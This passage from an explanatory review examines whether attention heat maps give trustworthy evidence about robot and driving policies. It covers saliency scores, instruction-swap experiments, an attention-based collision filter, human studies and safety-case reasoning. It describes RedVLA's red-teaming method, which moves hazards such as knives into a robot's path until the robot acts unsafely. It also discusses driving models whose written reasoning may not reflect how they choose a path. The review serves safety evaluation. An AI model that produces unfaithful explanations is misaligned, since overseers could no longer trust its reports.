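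The score also assumes that the policy has one main way of doing the task. If an arm could pass a cup on the left or the right, a slight blur might switch it from one good path to the other and give a large score to a patch that matters little. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Computing one map takes 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for one run of the policy, so ISS is suited to analysing recordings rather than live monitoring.

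### Does reliance on the background predict failure?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then turn the map into a single number. They divide each picture into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential patches that fall in the "everything else" region:

NMR = influential patches on irrelevant background / all influential patches

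By default, the influential patches are the highest-scoring ones that together make up 10% of the total score. If there are 20 of them and 5 lie on the wall, NMR is 0.25. A policy that ignores the background would score 0.

To compare ISS with attention maps, the researchers altered the irrelevant regions in 1,000 recorded episodes by changing textures, warping shapes or hiding patches. A faithful map should change more when the action changes more. The correlation between the two changes was 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and ISS had the higher correlation under all three alterations. However, the test favored ISS, which is calculated from changes in the action, which the test also measures. The attention map came from an encoder that has no information about the instruction or the action. An attention map taken from the action tokens might have done better.

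Policies also succeeded less often on tasks with higher NMR, where more of their influential patches lay on the background. The correlation across 41 simulated tasks was −0.77, which is strong, but it is weaker evidence that NMR predicts success than its size suggests. The researchers tried five cut-offs for "influential", and −0.77 is the strongest result. They also pooled 18 tasks that π0.5 had trained on, where it succeeded 59% of the time, with 23 new ones, where it succeeded 24% of the time. If the policy relies more on the background whenever a task is unfamiliar, pooling would produce a negative correlation even if NMR did not predict which of the new tasks would go badly. The paper doesn't report the correlation within the new tasks, which a developer would want to know.

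It is also unclear whether a high NMR leads to failure or results from it. The researchers appear to have calculated NMR and success from the same trials, so a robot may have produced a high NMR because it had already missed the cup and was hovering over bare table.

The definition of "irrelevant" is a bigger problem for safety. A robot arm should react to a hand that reaches into its workspace, but because the hand isn't part of the task, that reaction would raise the policy's NMR. A low NMR may therefore be a bad sign in a policy that works near people, even though it is a good sign in one that only needs to ignore the background.

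### Bright knives and dark bottles

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately add hazards to a robot's scene while keeping its original task possible. Their program records where the robot's gripper normally travels during the task, places an object such as a knife or a wine bottle there, and moves it closer to the gripper's path after each attempt until the robot does something unsafe. The program worked against all six VLA models they tested, and against π0.5 it produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 95.5% of trials. In 64% of trials, π0.5 behaved unsafely and also completed its task, so a test that recorded only task success would have counted those runs as successes.

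An appendix describes attention maps for 11 of the unsafe runs, six by π0.5's predecessor π0 and five by π0.5.

| | Map covered the hazard or object at risk | Map mostly or entirely missed it |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 4 runs (knife in three, mug) | 2 runs (book, wine bottle) |
| π0.5 | 3 runs (knife, wine bottle, book) | 2 runs (wine bottle, cabinet) |

In one run, π0 had to put a black bowl on a plate, and the attention map highlighted a knife for nearly the whole run. The run belongs to a category in which the robot wrongly grasps or handles a dangerous object. In similar runs, the robot picked up a knife that lay across the rim of the bowl and carried it to the plate. Someone watching the map might reasonably feel reassured that the robot had registered the danger, even though a knife can be just as bright when the robot is about to grab it as when it is about to avoid it.

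In the runs where the map missed the object, the picture at least looked wrong. π0.5 pressed against a cabinet for a long time while the map never covered it. A viewer could have noticed this, but only by already knowing to check the cabinet.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the maps to sort the failures into two kinds. If the map misses the hazard, they suspect the model failed to locate it. If the map covers the hazard, they suspect the model located it but didn't take the danger into account. They describe the maps as diagnostic rather than causal, and that caution is necessary. When the map highlights a knife, this doesn't prove that the network represents it as a knife, let alone as sharp. When the map doesn't highlight a bottle, the network may still have detected it through another attention head or camera. Swapping the knife for a spoon of the same size would be more informative.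 If the arm moves in the same way, the danger didn't affect its movement, whatever the network detected there.

Eleven chosen examples, all of them unsafe, also can't show whether the maps look different in safe runs.

### Instructions that don't change the target

A heat map can also make a policy seem to follow instructions that it barely uses. In many robot data sets, a given scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can learn what to pick up from the scene alone, much as a driving policy can learn to brake for the brake lights ahead instead of the pedestrian. If the instruction asks for the tomato sauce, the map highlights the tomato sauce, and the arm picks it up, a viewer will conclude that the instruction determined the choice, even though the policy may have relied on the scene.

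*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The first four rows of the table are from simulations and the last two are from real robots.

| | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
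| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four models completed at least 98% of these simulated tasks. π0.5 still completed 65% of them when the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence. On another set of tasks, where the same scene allows several goals, random sentences cut its success rate from 98% to 12%, so the models do use language when the scene doesn't determine the goal.

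Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the new target from the vectors for the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes were almost always right. This is an easy test, because the target's name is one of those words, but it rules out the explanation that the models had discarded the information. Changing the instruction also changed the intermediate action predictions, but not by enough, or not in the right direction, to send the arm to the other object.

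Finding something inside a controller, whether with a probe or a heat map, doesn't show that the controller uses it to choose actions. An engineer who learned that a driving policy represents pedestrians with near-perfect accuracy would know that the policy could brake for them, but not whether it would.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. When they blocked π0.5's action tokens from attending to the words of the instruction, success fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The words can still affect the robot's actions by altering the image tokens beforehand, and blocking the exchange between words and image tokens reduced success from 96% to 11.5% on the tasks with several possible goals. Some of their edits to the instructions hardly changed what the robot did.

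Jiang and colleagues also show one attention map from a run in which the instruction had changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. In the image, attention from the word for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. An engineer who saw this map would have had good reason to expect the mistake. But it is a single example, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the misplaced attention caused the error. The engineer would also have had to change the instruction first, since the map looks correct with the original one, and could then have seen the mistake without the map by watching which bottle the arm went for.

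### A safety filter that reads one attention head

The best case for attention maps in robots comes from a system that shows them to nobody. A robot that must not hit anything still has to touch the object it is picking up, so a collision filter needs to know which object that is. Earlier filters asked a separate vision-language model, which is slow, so they asked once at the start and couldn't keep up if things moved. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get the answer from π0.5's own attention. Their system, KNOWS, repeats four steps 20 times a second:

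1. π0.5 proposes a movement.
2. A separate object detector locates every movable object. KNOWS represents each one, and the gripper, as an ellipsoid.
3. KNOWS takes the attention from the action tokens to the main camera's image in one head, number 3 in layer 12. It adds up the attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the picture, so that large objects don't win just by being large. The object with the highest result counts as the target. If the lead over the runner-up is too small, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle.
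4. The filter changes the proposed movement as little as possible while keeping the gripper clear of the obstacles.

The last step uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the gripper may use up the remaining gap. If h is the gap to an obstacle, the next movement must satisfy

h_next ≥ (1 − γ) h_now

With γ = 0.2, for example, a gripper 10 cm from a bottle must still be at least 8 cm away after the next step. If no movement satisfies the rule for every obstacle, the robot stops.

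Park and colleagues used four sets of simulated tasks to compare KNOWS with π0.5 alone and with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table shows the share of runs with a collision. Each rate in the first four rows is based on about 200 runs.

| | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle, Spatial tasks | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
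| Moving obstacle, Object tasks | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Moving obstacle, Goal tasks | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Moving obstacle, Long tasks | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |
| Still obstacle, average of eight conditions | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. On the Spatial tasks with a moving obstacle, the share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 14.5% with no filter to 54.5% with KNOWS.

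The results are weaker with stationary obstacles, where KNOWS had more collisions than the fixed filter in seven of the eight conditions. On one set of Long tasks, its collision rate was 39.5%, compared with 14.0% for the fixed filter. KNOWS also sometimes kept the robot from finishing a task. On the Spatial tasks with a moving obstacle, π0.5 completed 86.5% without a filter and 66.5% with KNOWS. The filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things.

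It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from attention. Unlike the fixed filter, KNOWS both reads the target from attention and tracks every object at each step. Tracking alone should help a great deal against a moving obstacle. Park and colleagues didn't separate the two effects by testing a version that tracked the objects but took the target from the simulator or from the words of the instruction. The experiment does show that the attention reading is accurate enough for the filter to work, and that each reading takes 0.8 milliseconds.

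To find the head, the researchers recorded every head during four runs, one for each Spatial task, and chose the one that put the most attention on the correct object. Four runs is a small sample, but the same head also worked on three sets of tasks not used to choose it. Only a few heads carried a strong signal, so averaging over all heads could have hidden it.

Attention from this head also predicted whether the robot would complete its task. In 80 runs of the Long tasks, 44 of them successful, Park and colleagues measured how much attention fell on the target before the robot had picked anything up. The AUC was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen success had more early attention on the target than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. Attention on the place where the object had to go, measured over the same period and adjusted for area, barely predicted success (AUC 0.55), so the signal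 is specific to the object the robot needs first.

Most published heat maps lack this kind of evidence, which compares successes with failures. But the 0.93 is the best of five statistics, and the same measure scored 0.78 over whole runs instead of the early part. The runs cover several tasks, and if some are harder and also have targets that attract less attention, the measure may partly reflect task difficulty. Failure here means an unfinished task, so a robot that confidently completes its task while knocking over a bottle would count as a success.

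The RedVLA runs suggest one way KNOWS could fail. KNOWS removes whatever the policy attends to most from the list of obstacles. If that is a knife lying on a bowl, KNOWS may treat the knife as the target and let the gripper close on it. Nobody has tested this combination, and the RedVLA maps may not come from the same head. But the head shows only where the arm is going, not whether it should go there.

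None of this shows whether people would benefit from seeing the map. KNOWS compares numbers from one carefully chosen attention head and defaults to caution when they are ambiguous, and a person looking at a coloured overlay does neither. The safeguard that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built for π0 doesn't use a heat map either. It feeds the model's internal signals to a small network trained to recognize unsafe runs, and it cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones.

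### Written reasoning in driving models

Some driving models write a short explanation before planning a path, such as "a fallen tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, so change lanes". This seems to avoid the ambiguity of a heat map, because it names the object and gives a reason. But in the terms of *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), such text can be functional (writing it improves the driving) without being faithful (reflecting how the model arrived at the path).

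One study examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models that first learn from demonstrations and then go through reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards for better paths. An annotator compared the models' reasoning before and after RL on 200 driving scenes and judged whether each text matched the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

If the path depended on the reasoning, better paths should have come with better reasoning, but the link was weak. The RL version's sideways positioning improved most reliably when its reasoning was also better, but it often improved when neither text matched the scene, and even when the earlier version's reasoning was better. Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right given one annotator and 200 scenes split into several categories. It shows that good driving is poor evidence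 that the text is true, but not that the model ignores its own text.

Overwriting the text would be a more direct test. If someone replaces the model's "keep lane" with "turn right", a model that acts on its reasoning should plan a right turn. If the path stays the same, the text did not affect it. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way but consider the test impractical as a training target. A developer could still run it on a sample of scenes.

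For training, they substitute a second network, called Pinocchio, that scores whether the text matches the image and whether each step follows from the one before. Rewarding the driving model for a high score improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training on path error alone. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations that the researchers created by editing images. This last result is more valuable because it comes from changing the scene.

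Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful model must produce consistent text, but that a model can also produce perfectly consistent text while computing its path in some other way. Training for consistency could therefore make explanations more persuasive without making them truer. Kaufman and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a car when its explanation is wrong. They would lose that warning if the model had learned to avoid obvious contradictions, whether or not its driving had improved.

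### Imitation, reinforcement learning and transfer

Nearly all this evidence comes from policies that learned by imitation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained their version of π0.5 on 3,600 recorded episodes, and the other robot policies here also learned from demonstrations. Only two models in this section, the later Alpamayo and the driving model trained with Pinocchio, received RL training. Most of the game agents in the earlier experiments learned by RL from the start. None of these studies tests whether findings about heat maps in imitation-trained policies hold for RL-trained ones, or the reverse.

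Attention weights should leave out the same information in policies trained with reinforcement learning (RL), because they have the same meaning however a network was trained. The measurements may not carry over. Imitation learning rewards a policy for matching the demonstrator, and if each scene always comes with one task, the policy can do that while ignoring the instruction. An RL policy that had to fetch different objects from the same scene would lose reward whenever it ignored the instruction, so it might not share the failure that Jiang and colleagues found. It would have other shortcuts, because RL favours any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator.

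A developer who continues training a policy with RL should therefore repeat the checks. Head 3 in layer 12 tracks the target in one trained version of π0.5, but further training could move that function to another head or spread it across several. The head's attention map might look much the same after such a change.

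## How researchers and engineers read heat maps

Most participants in the experiments so far were not experts in machine learning. The people who review evidence about a robot or a car usually are, and they may be less likely to trust a map just because it looks sensible. Image experiments with experts in other fields had mixed results. Maps helped factory inspectors but did little for clinicians who were following a biased model. Those participants were experts in electronics or lungs, whereas a safety reviewer needs to know how a network can fail and what a map of it measures.

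### Data scientists and planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people with that kind of expertise. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, built six of those problems into an exercise, and watched 11 data scientists work through it. The exercise used a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants had a tutorial and a tool that charted how much each feature, such as age, contributed to the predictions. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the actual calculation.

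Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Age set to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
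| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The same employer entered under three names | 1 |

The first two are general cautions that an experienced data scientist could raise without studying a chart. The other four were in the data, but participants noticed them on only 11 of 44 occasions. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

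The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant saw that 38 seemed to raise income the most, wasn't sure why, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The chart was faithful, since the model did treat 38-year-olds differently, but the participant mistook evidence of a flaw for a fact about income. An engineer could make the same mistake with the driving policy that relies on the brake lights ahead.

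Several participants said they trusted the tools because of the charts, or because the tools were popular. One called the display "very transparent, and that makes me trust it more". But Kaur and colleagues didn't compare polished charts with plain ones, so they couldn't measure how much polish added to confidence. They also had no group without a tool, so they couldn't tell whether the charts caused people to miss anything. Scores on a trust questionnaire hardly changed during the exercise.

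In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine learning experience saw charts of the same models. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was significantly less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model about as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Depending on the chart, 2% to 6% could accurately say what its score axis measured, and about half didn't understand it at all.

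People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, and Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. One person with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts, while another with two months worried about the spike in age.

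### Reading human concepts into bright patches

Researchers who publish saliency maps have an advantage over these data scientists because they usually trained the network themselves. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. All the claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 (87%) also explained its behaviour. The researchers ran a further experiment for only the three claims described earlier.

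Some explanations describe the agent as if it were a person. In a racing game, the bright region moved from the other cars to the mileage counter when the agent had 13 cars left to pass, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In a submarine game, other researchers wrote that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could disprove this claim. The diver would be just as bright on the heat map, and the agent would still shoot it, if the agent fired at everything or if it could tell divers from enemies but had never learned to spare them. A testable version would need a prediction, for example that the agent does the same thing when an enemy replaces the diver.

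Other claims were testable, but nobody tested them. One was that the racing agent recognized dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and got ready for the next race. Recolouring the sky would have been a simple way to test this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting claims based on heat maps into three parts: which objects are bright, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. For a driving policy, a claim might be that the pedestrian is bright, the network has learned to recognize pedestrians, and the car therefore brakes for them. The map is evidence only for the first part. Viewers fill in the other two from their own experience of driving, in which they brake when they see a pedestrian. Expertise may not help much, because engineers have as much of that experience as anyone else.

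The survey's percentages describe the habits of a few research groups up to 2019. A single paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims.

### Chosen maps in recent robot papers

Robotics researchers still draw similar conclusions from attention maps. In *AimBot*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw lines and crosshairs on a robot's camera images to show where its gripper is pointing. They compare attention maps from policies trained with and without these marks, and write that the more concentrated attention "facilitates better task understanding and execution".

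Their maps come from a single attention head, number 11 in layer 1, and they don't explain why they chose it. The policy's language model has about a thousand heads. If only 1% of them happened to highlight the right object, a researcher looking for a convincing picture would have about ten to choose from. Park and colleagues also used a single head for their collision filter, but they described how they selected it, and they then tested it on other tasks.

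The same paper contains much better evidence that the marks work. Three policies succeeded in 126 of 150 real-robot trials with the marks and 90 of 150 without them. When Dai and colleagues deliberately misaligned the marks in training and testing, one policy's success on long simulated tasks fell from 91.0% to 77.4%. This drop shows that accurate marks matter, without relying on a heat map. The paper includes no study of how people interpret the maps.

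How researchers colour a map can also determine what it seems to show. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts as well as successful ones to train robot policies. It concludes from maps of attention between the action tokens and the image that the policy "dynamically grounds decision-making on task-relevant contact regions" and not on the background. But the maps colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention, so at least 90% of it is not shown, and most of that could be on the background.

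Liu and colleagues tested the policy on a real robot, where it completed 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 for π0.5. They could have checked whether the maps looked different when the robot was about to fail, as it did in 49 trials. The main paper includes neither that comparison nor a study with people.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, make an explicit claim about trust. They write that their attention maps "mirror human strategies, enhancing trust in robotic systems". The maps do so because of how they trained the policy, which was to minimize

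L = L_action + λ D_KL(G ‖ S)

The first term penalizes wrong actions. In the second, G is a prediction of where a person would look, S is the policy's attention from the instruction to the image, and D_KL measures how far S is from G. The number λ sets the weight of that difference.

With λ at 0.001, average success on four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. The policy also did better under changed lighting and camera noise, and on a real robot. These results are good reasons to use the method, but the researchers did not measure whether the maps made anyone trust the robot more. The only people in the study were volunteers who watched videos while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

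If the maps did increase trust, the increase might not be warranted. A viewer who sees attention on the right object will take it as a sign that the policy understands the task, but training pushed the attention towards the places where a person would look. A stronger penalty should normally bring the attention closer to human gaze, but average success fell to 41.6% with λ at 10, so the most human-looking maps may well have come from the worst policy.

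Pani and Yang also publish a heat map from a failed attempt, in which the attention is on a cabinet handle instead of the bowl the robot had to pick up. Engineers need more examples like this, and a count of how often the map looks normal when the robot fails.

### Stopping once the map looks right

An engineer who gets a strange-looking heat map will probably try another head, another layer or a different colour scale, but has no obvious reason to continue once a map looks sensible. This selective searching can make a sensible-looking map almost worthless as evidence.

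Suppose a randomly chosen map looks sensible for 80% of sound policies and 30% of flawed ones. A sound policy is then about 2.7 times as likely as a flawed one to produce a sensible map. Now suppose the engineer tries up to five maps and stops at the first sensible one. If the attempts are independent, the engineer will find one for nearly every sound policy, but also for 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the flawed ones. Finding a sensible map is now weaker evidence that the policy is sound, because it is only 1.2 times as likely with a sound policy as with a flawed one. Maps from the same network tend to resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller. But a colleague who sees only the final map can't tell how many attempts it took.

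Kaur and colleagues observed a related problem when one participant ran several tests on the census data, found that average ages were consistent with the SHAP results, said "All's good!" and gave a confidence rating of 7 out of 7. The tests and SHAP agreed because both relied on the same corrupted data. A second heat map of the same network on the same scenes could reassure an engineer in the same way.

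### How often researchers test explanations on people

Pani and Yang claim an effect on people without testing it, which is common in research on explainable AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Those 128 were 54% of the relevant papers they read, but only 0.7% of all the papers they found.

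The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, and the abstract of Kaur and colleagues' paper contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. But smaller reviews they cite found higher rates. In one, 1 in 5 of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated explanations with users, and in another, 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning had. A fifth to a third is probably a better estimate for research of that kind, which still leaves most explanations untested on people.

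Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't say how many people took part. Many studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, and neither approach measures whether people can detect errors. Some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts were badly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped design, so a developer's confidence in a heat map can't replace a test.

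All these surveys count what researchers wrote, not what happened afterwards. An untested claim about a heat map can be true, and the surveys contain no case of anyone deploying an unsafe controller because of a heat map. The three robot papers also measured success rates, and a company would presumably do more testing than a conference paper requires. To link heat maps to accidents, investigators would need records of what reviewers looked at before approving a controller, and a way to judge what the reviewers would have decided without the map.

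## Heat maps as evidence in a safety case

Before a company deploys a learned controller on a road or factory floor, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. In nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, that decision often relies on a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Usually, the developer writes the case and an independent reviewer assesses it, assuming the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A developer could include heat maps as evidence, and their value would depend on which claim they are meant to support.

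### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians at crossings in daylight". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as the results of 500 simulated crossings. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the simulator is realistic enough for its results to hold on real roads. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several existing safety cases for learned driving components, including one for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

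A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, which could affect the crossing example as follows:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The car hit a pedestrian at a crossing in daylight.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Most of the 500 runs used the same crossing.
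- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between them. Simulated pedestrians stand out more than real ones do, so the car may brake for them and not for people.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes earlier advice that a systematic search for defeaters can counteract confirmation bias. An engineer who stops looking for defeaters once a heat map seems sensible has not done a systematic search.

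Safety cases can create unwarranted trust too. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### From a bright pedestrian to a safe car

The usual argument from a heat map is that the map highlights the right object, so the controller uses the right cue and will therefore act safely. In full, this argument has at least five steps, and each needs its own assumption.

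| Step | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian is bright, so that region influenced the path | The map is faithful | The network attended to the region, but the path depended on other inputs |
| The region influenced the path, so the policy responds to the pedestrian | Nothing else in the region matters | The policy responds to the painted crossing behind the person |
| It responds to this pedestrian, so it responds to pedestrians generally | The chosen frames are representative | Every frame came from a successful drive in daylight |
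| It responds to pedestrians, so it brakes for them | The response has the right direction, strength and timing | The policy brakes too late, or speeds up |
| It brakes for pedestrians, so it is safe | It handles every other hazard too | It doesn't brake for a fallen cyclist |

A heat map can look perfect even when any of these defeaters holds. Most of them undercut the inference from the map to the safety claim, so collecting more maps of the same kind does not resolve them.

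An intervention test avoids some of these steps. If the developer removes the pedestrian in a simulator and the car no longer brakes, the pedestrian's presence caused the braking, regardless of what a heat map shows. The developer can also measure the direction and timing of the response. The developer still has to argue that the tested scenes are representative, that the simulator is realistic and that the car can handle other hazards.

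An argument also becomes less certain as it relies on more assumptions. If each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Barrett and colleagues made a similar calculation for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

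Numerical confidence estimates are useful mainly for comparing arguments. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 safety practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view. Many doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated judgment to one trustworthy number.

### How much a good map is worth

A rough calculation can still show why a good map should change an engineer's mind so little. Suppose the engineer is already 90% sure that a policy uses sound cues, perhaps because it has driven well in tests. Maps look right for 95% of sound policies and for 80% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's belief after seeing a good map should be

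P(sound | good map) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 91.4%

Suppose the engineer instead runs an intervention test that 95% of sound policies and 20% of unsound ones pass. The table shows both possible results of each check.

| Result | Sound policies | Unsound policies | Belief that the policy is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | – | 90.0% |
| Map looks right | 95% | 80% | 91.4% |
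| Map looks wrong | 5% | 20% | 69.2% |
| Intervention test passed | 95% | 20% | 97.7% |
| Intervention test failed | 5% | 80% | 36.0% |

These rates are illustrative, because none of the driving or robot studies described earlier measured how often maps look right for sound and unsound policies. If unsound policies produced a good map only 40% of the time, a good map would raise belief that the policy is sound to 95.5% and would be reasonably good evidence. But a rate of 80% isn't extreme when the developer can choose the map, as the earlier example of an engineer trying up to five maps showed.

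A safety case that reported only the final 91.4% would make the map seem far more useful than it was, because nearly all of that confidence existed beforehand. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the weight of evidence by how much it changes belief. One measure is simply the difference

P(claim | evidence) − P(claim)

which is 1.4 percentage points for the good map and 7.7 for the passed test.

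About nine good maps would support a policy's soundness as much as one passed test if the maps were independent, but maps of the same network are not. Suppose that after one good map, a second looks right for 99% of sound policies and 97% of unsound ones. The second map would raise belief that the policy is sound only from 91.4% to 91.6%, because it would probably look right even if the policy were unsound. A formula from Barrett and colleagues also implies that additional evidence helps most when, given the earlier evidence, it would be surprising if the claim were false.

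A map that looks wrong has a much larger effect, lowering belief by about 21 points. This makes maps more useful for raising doubts than for removing them, as long as the engineer investigates a strange map instead of replacing it with a nicer one.

### Maps and failure rates

Even if every step of the argument from the map held, the safety case would still lack an estimate of how often the controller fails. For that, the developer needs trials. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the developer needs enough trials that a controller failing exactly that often would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

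0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that a controller fails less than once in a thousand trials. If there is one failure, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim. Claiming less than one failure in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, which is one reason developers rely on simulators.

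The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions in which the controller will work, and the controller must stay the same throughout. Frames from a single drive are not independent, so 3,000 of them are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Trials in a simulator establish a failure rate only for the simulator, and the developer needs a separate argument that this rate applies to the road.

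One reply is that tests are convincing only if we know why the controller passed them. The driving policy that brakes for brake lights instead of pedestrians might pass 3,000 ordinary trials, because in most of them a car ahead brakes too. That is a good reason to find out which cue a policy uses. Knowing the cue helps a developer choose trials that would expose this policy, such as ones in which a pedestrian steps out and there is no car ahead, but it cannot replace those trials.

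### The case for using maps

Heat maps take little effort to make and can lead viewers to suspect problems they hadn't thought of, such as the reliance on hint pixels in Breakout or the missing penalty in Ms. Pac-Man. This helps a safety case even if no map appears in it, because the developer fixes the flaw before testing the final controller.

Maps can also help a developer decide what to test. A street scene contains too many objects and conditions to vary in every combination, as Bilodeau and colleagues' calculation about the number of runs implies. If the map is bright over a billboard, the developer can change the billboard first. But testing only the bright areas would leave out anything the map misses, so some tests have to come from a separate analysis of possible hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

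After an accident, investigators can make heat maps from the recorded camera images and use them to decide which parts of the scene to alter in a replay. Investigators who know that the car hit a cyclist will be tempted to explain the crash by a dark patch over the cyclist, so they should compare the map with maps from similar drives that ended safely. If cyclists are usually dark on those maps too, the dark patch doesn't explain the crash.

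In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) count a heat map that highlights the expected feature as evidence that a model works properly. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British regulatory principle for deciding when a risk is small enough. Their example is a network that classifies X-rays of steel welds as sound or as having one of three defects. In an X-ray of a weld with missing metal, both a plain gradient map and a Grad-CAM map highlighted the dark line where the metal was missing. Di Francesco and colleagues call this match "evidence towards the model's valid decision process". They also say a mismatch would call for a risk assessment, because the network might have found a new feature or might generalize poorly.

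This approach suits weld inspection better than driving because an expert can look at the highlighted spot and see the defect, as in the Siemens factory. A mismatch between the highlighted spot and the defect would also be a useful warning, for the same reason that a bad map lowers belief so much in the example above.

But the evidence is a single X-ray that the network classified correctly, showing the only type of defect it recognized every time in testing (in all 60 welds). The network classified nine of the 109 welds with cracks or small holes as sound, and maps of those nine would have been more informative. If they also highlighted the defects, a sensible-looking map would be no sign that the network had classified the weld correctly.

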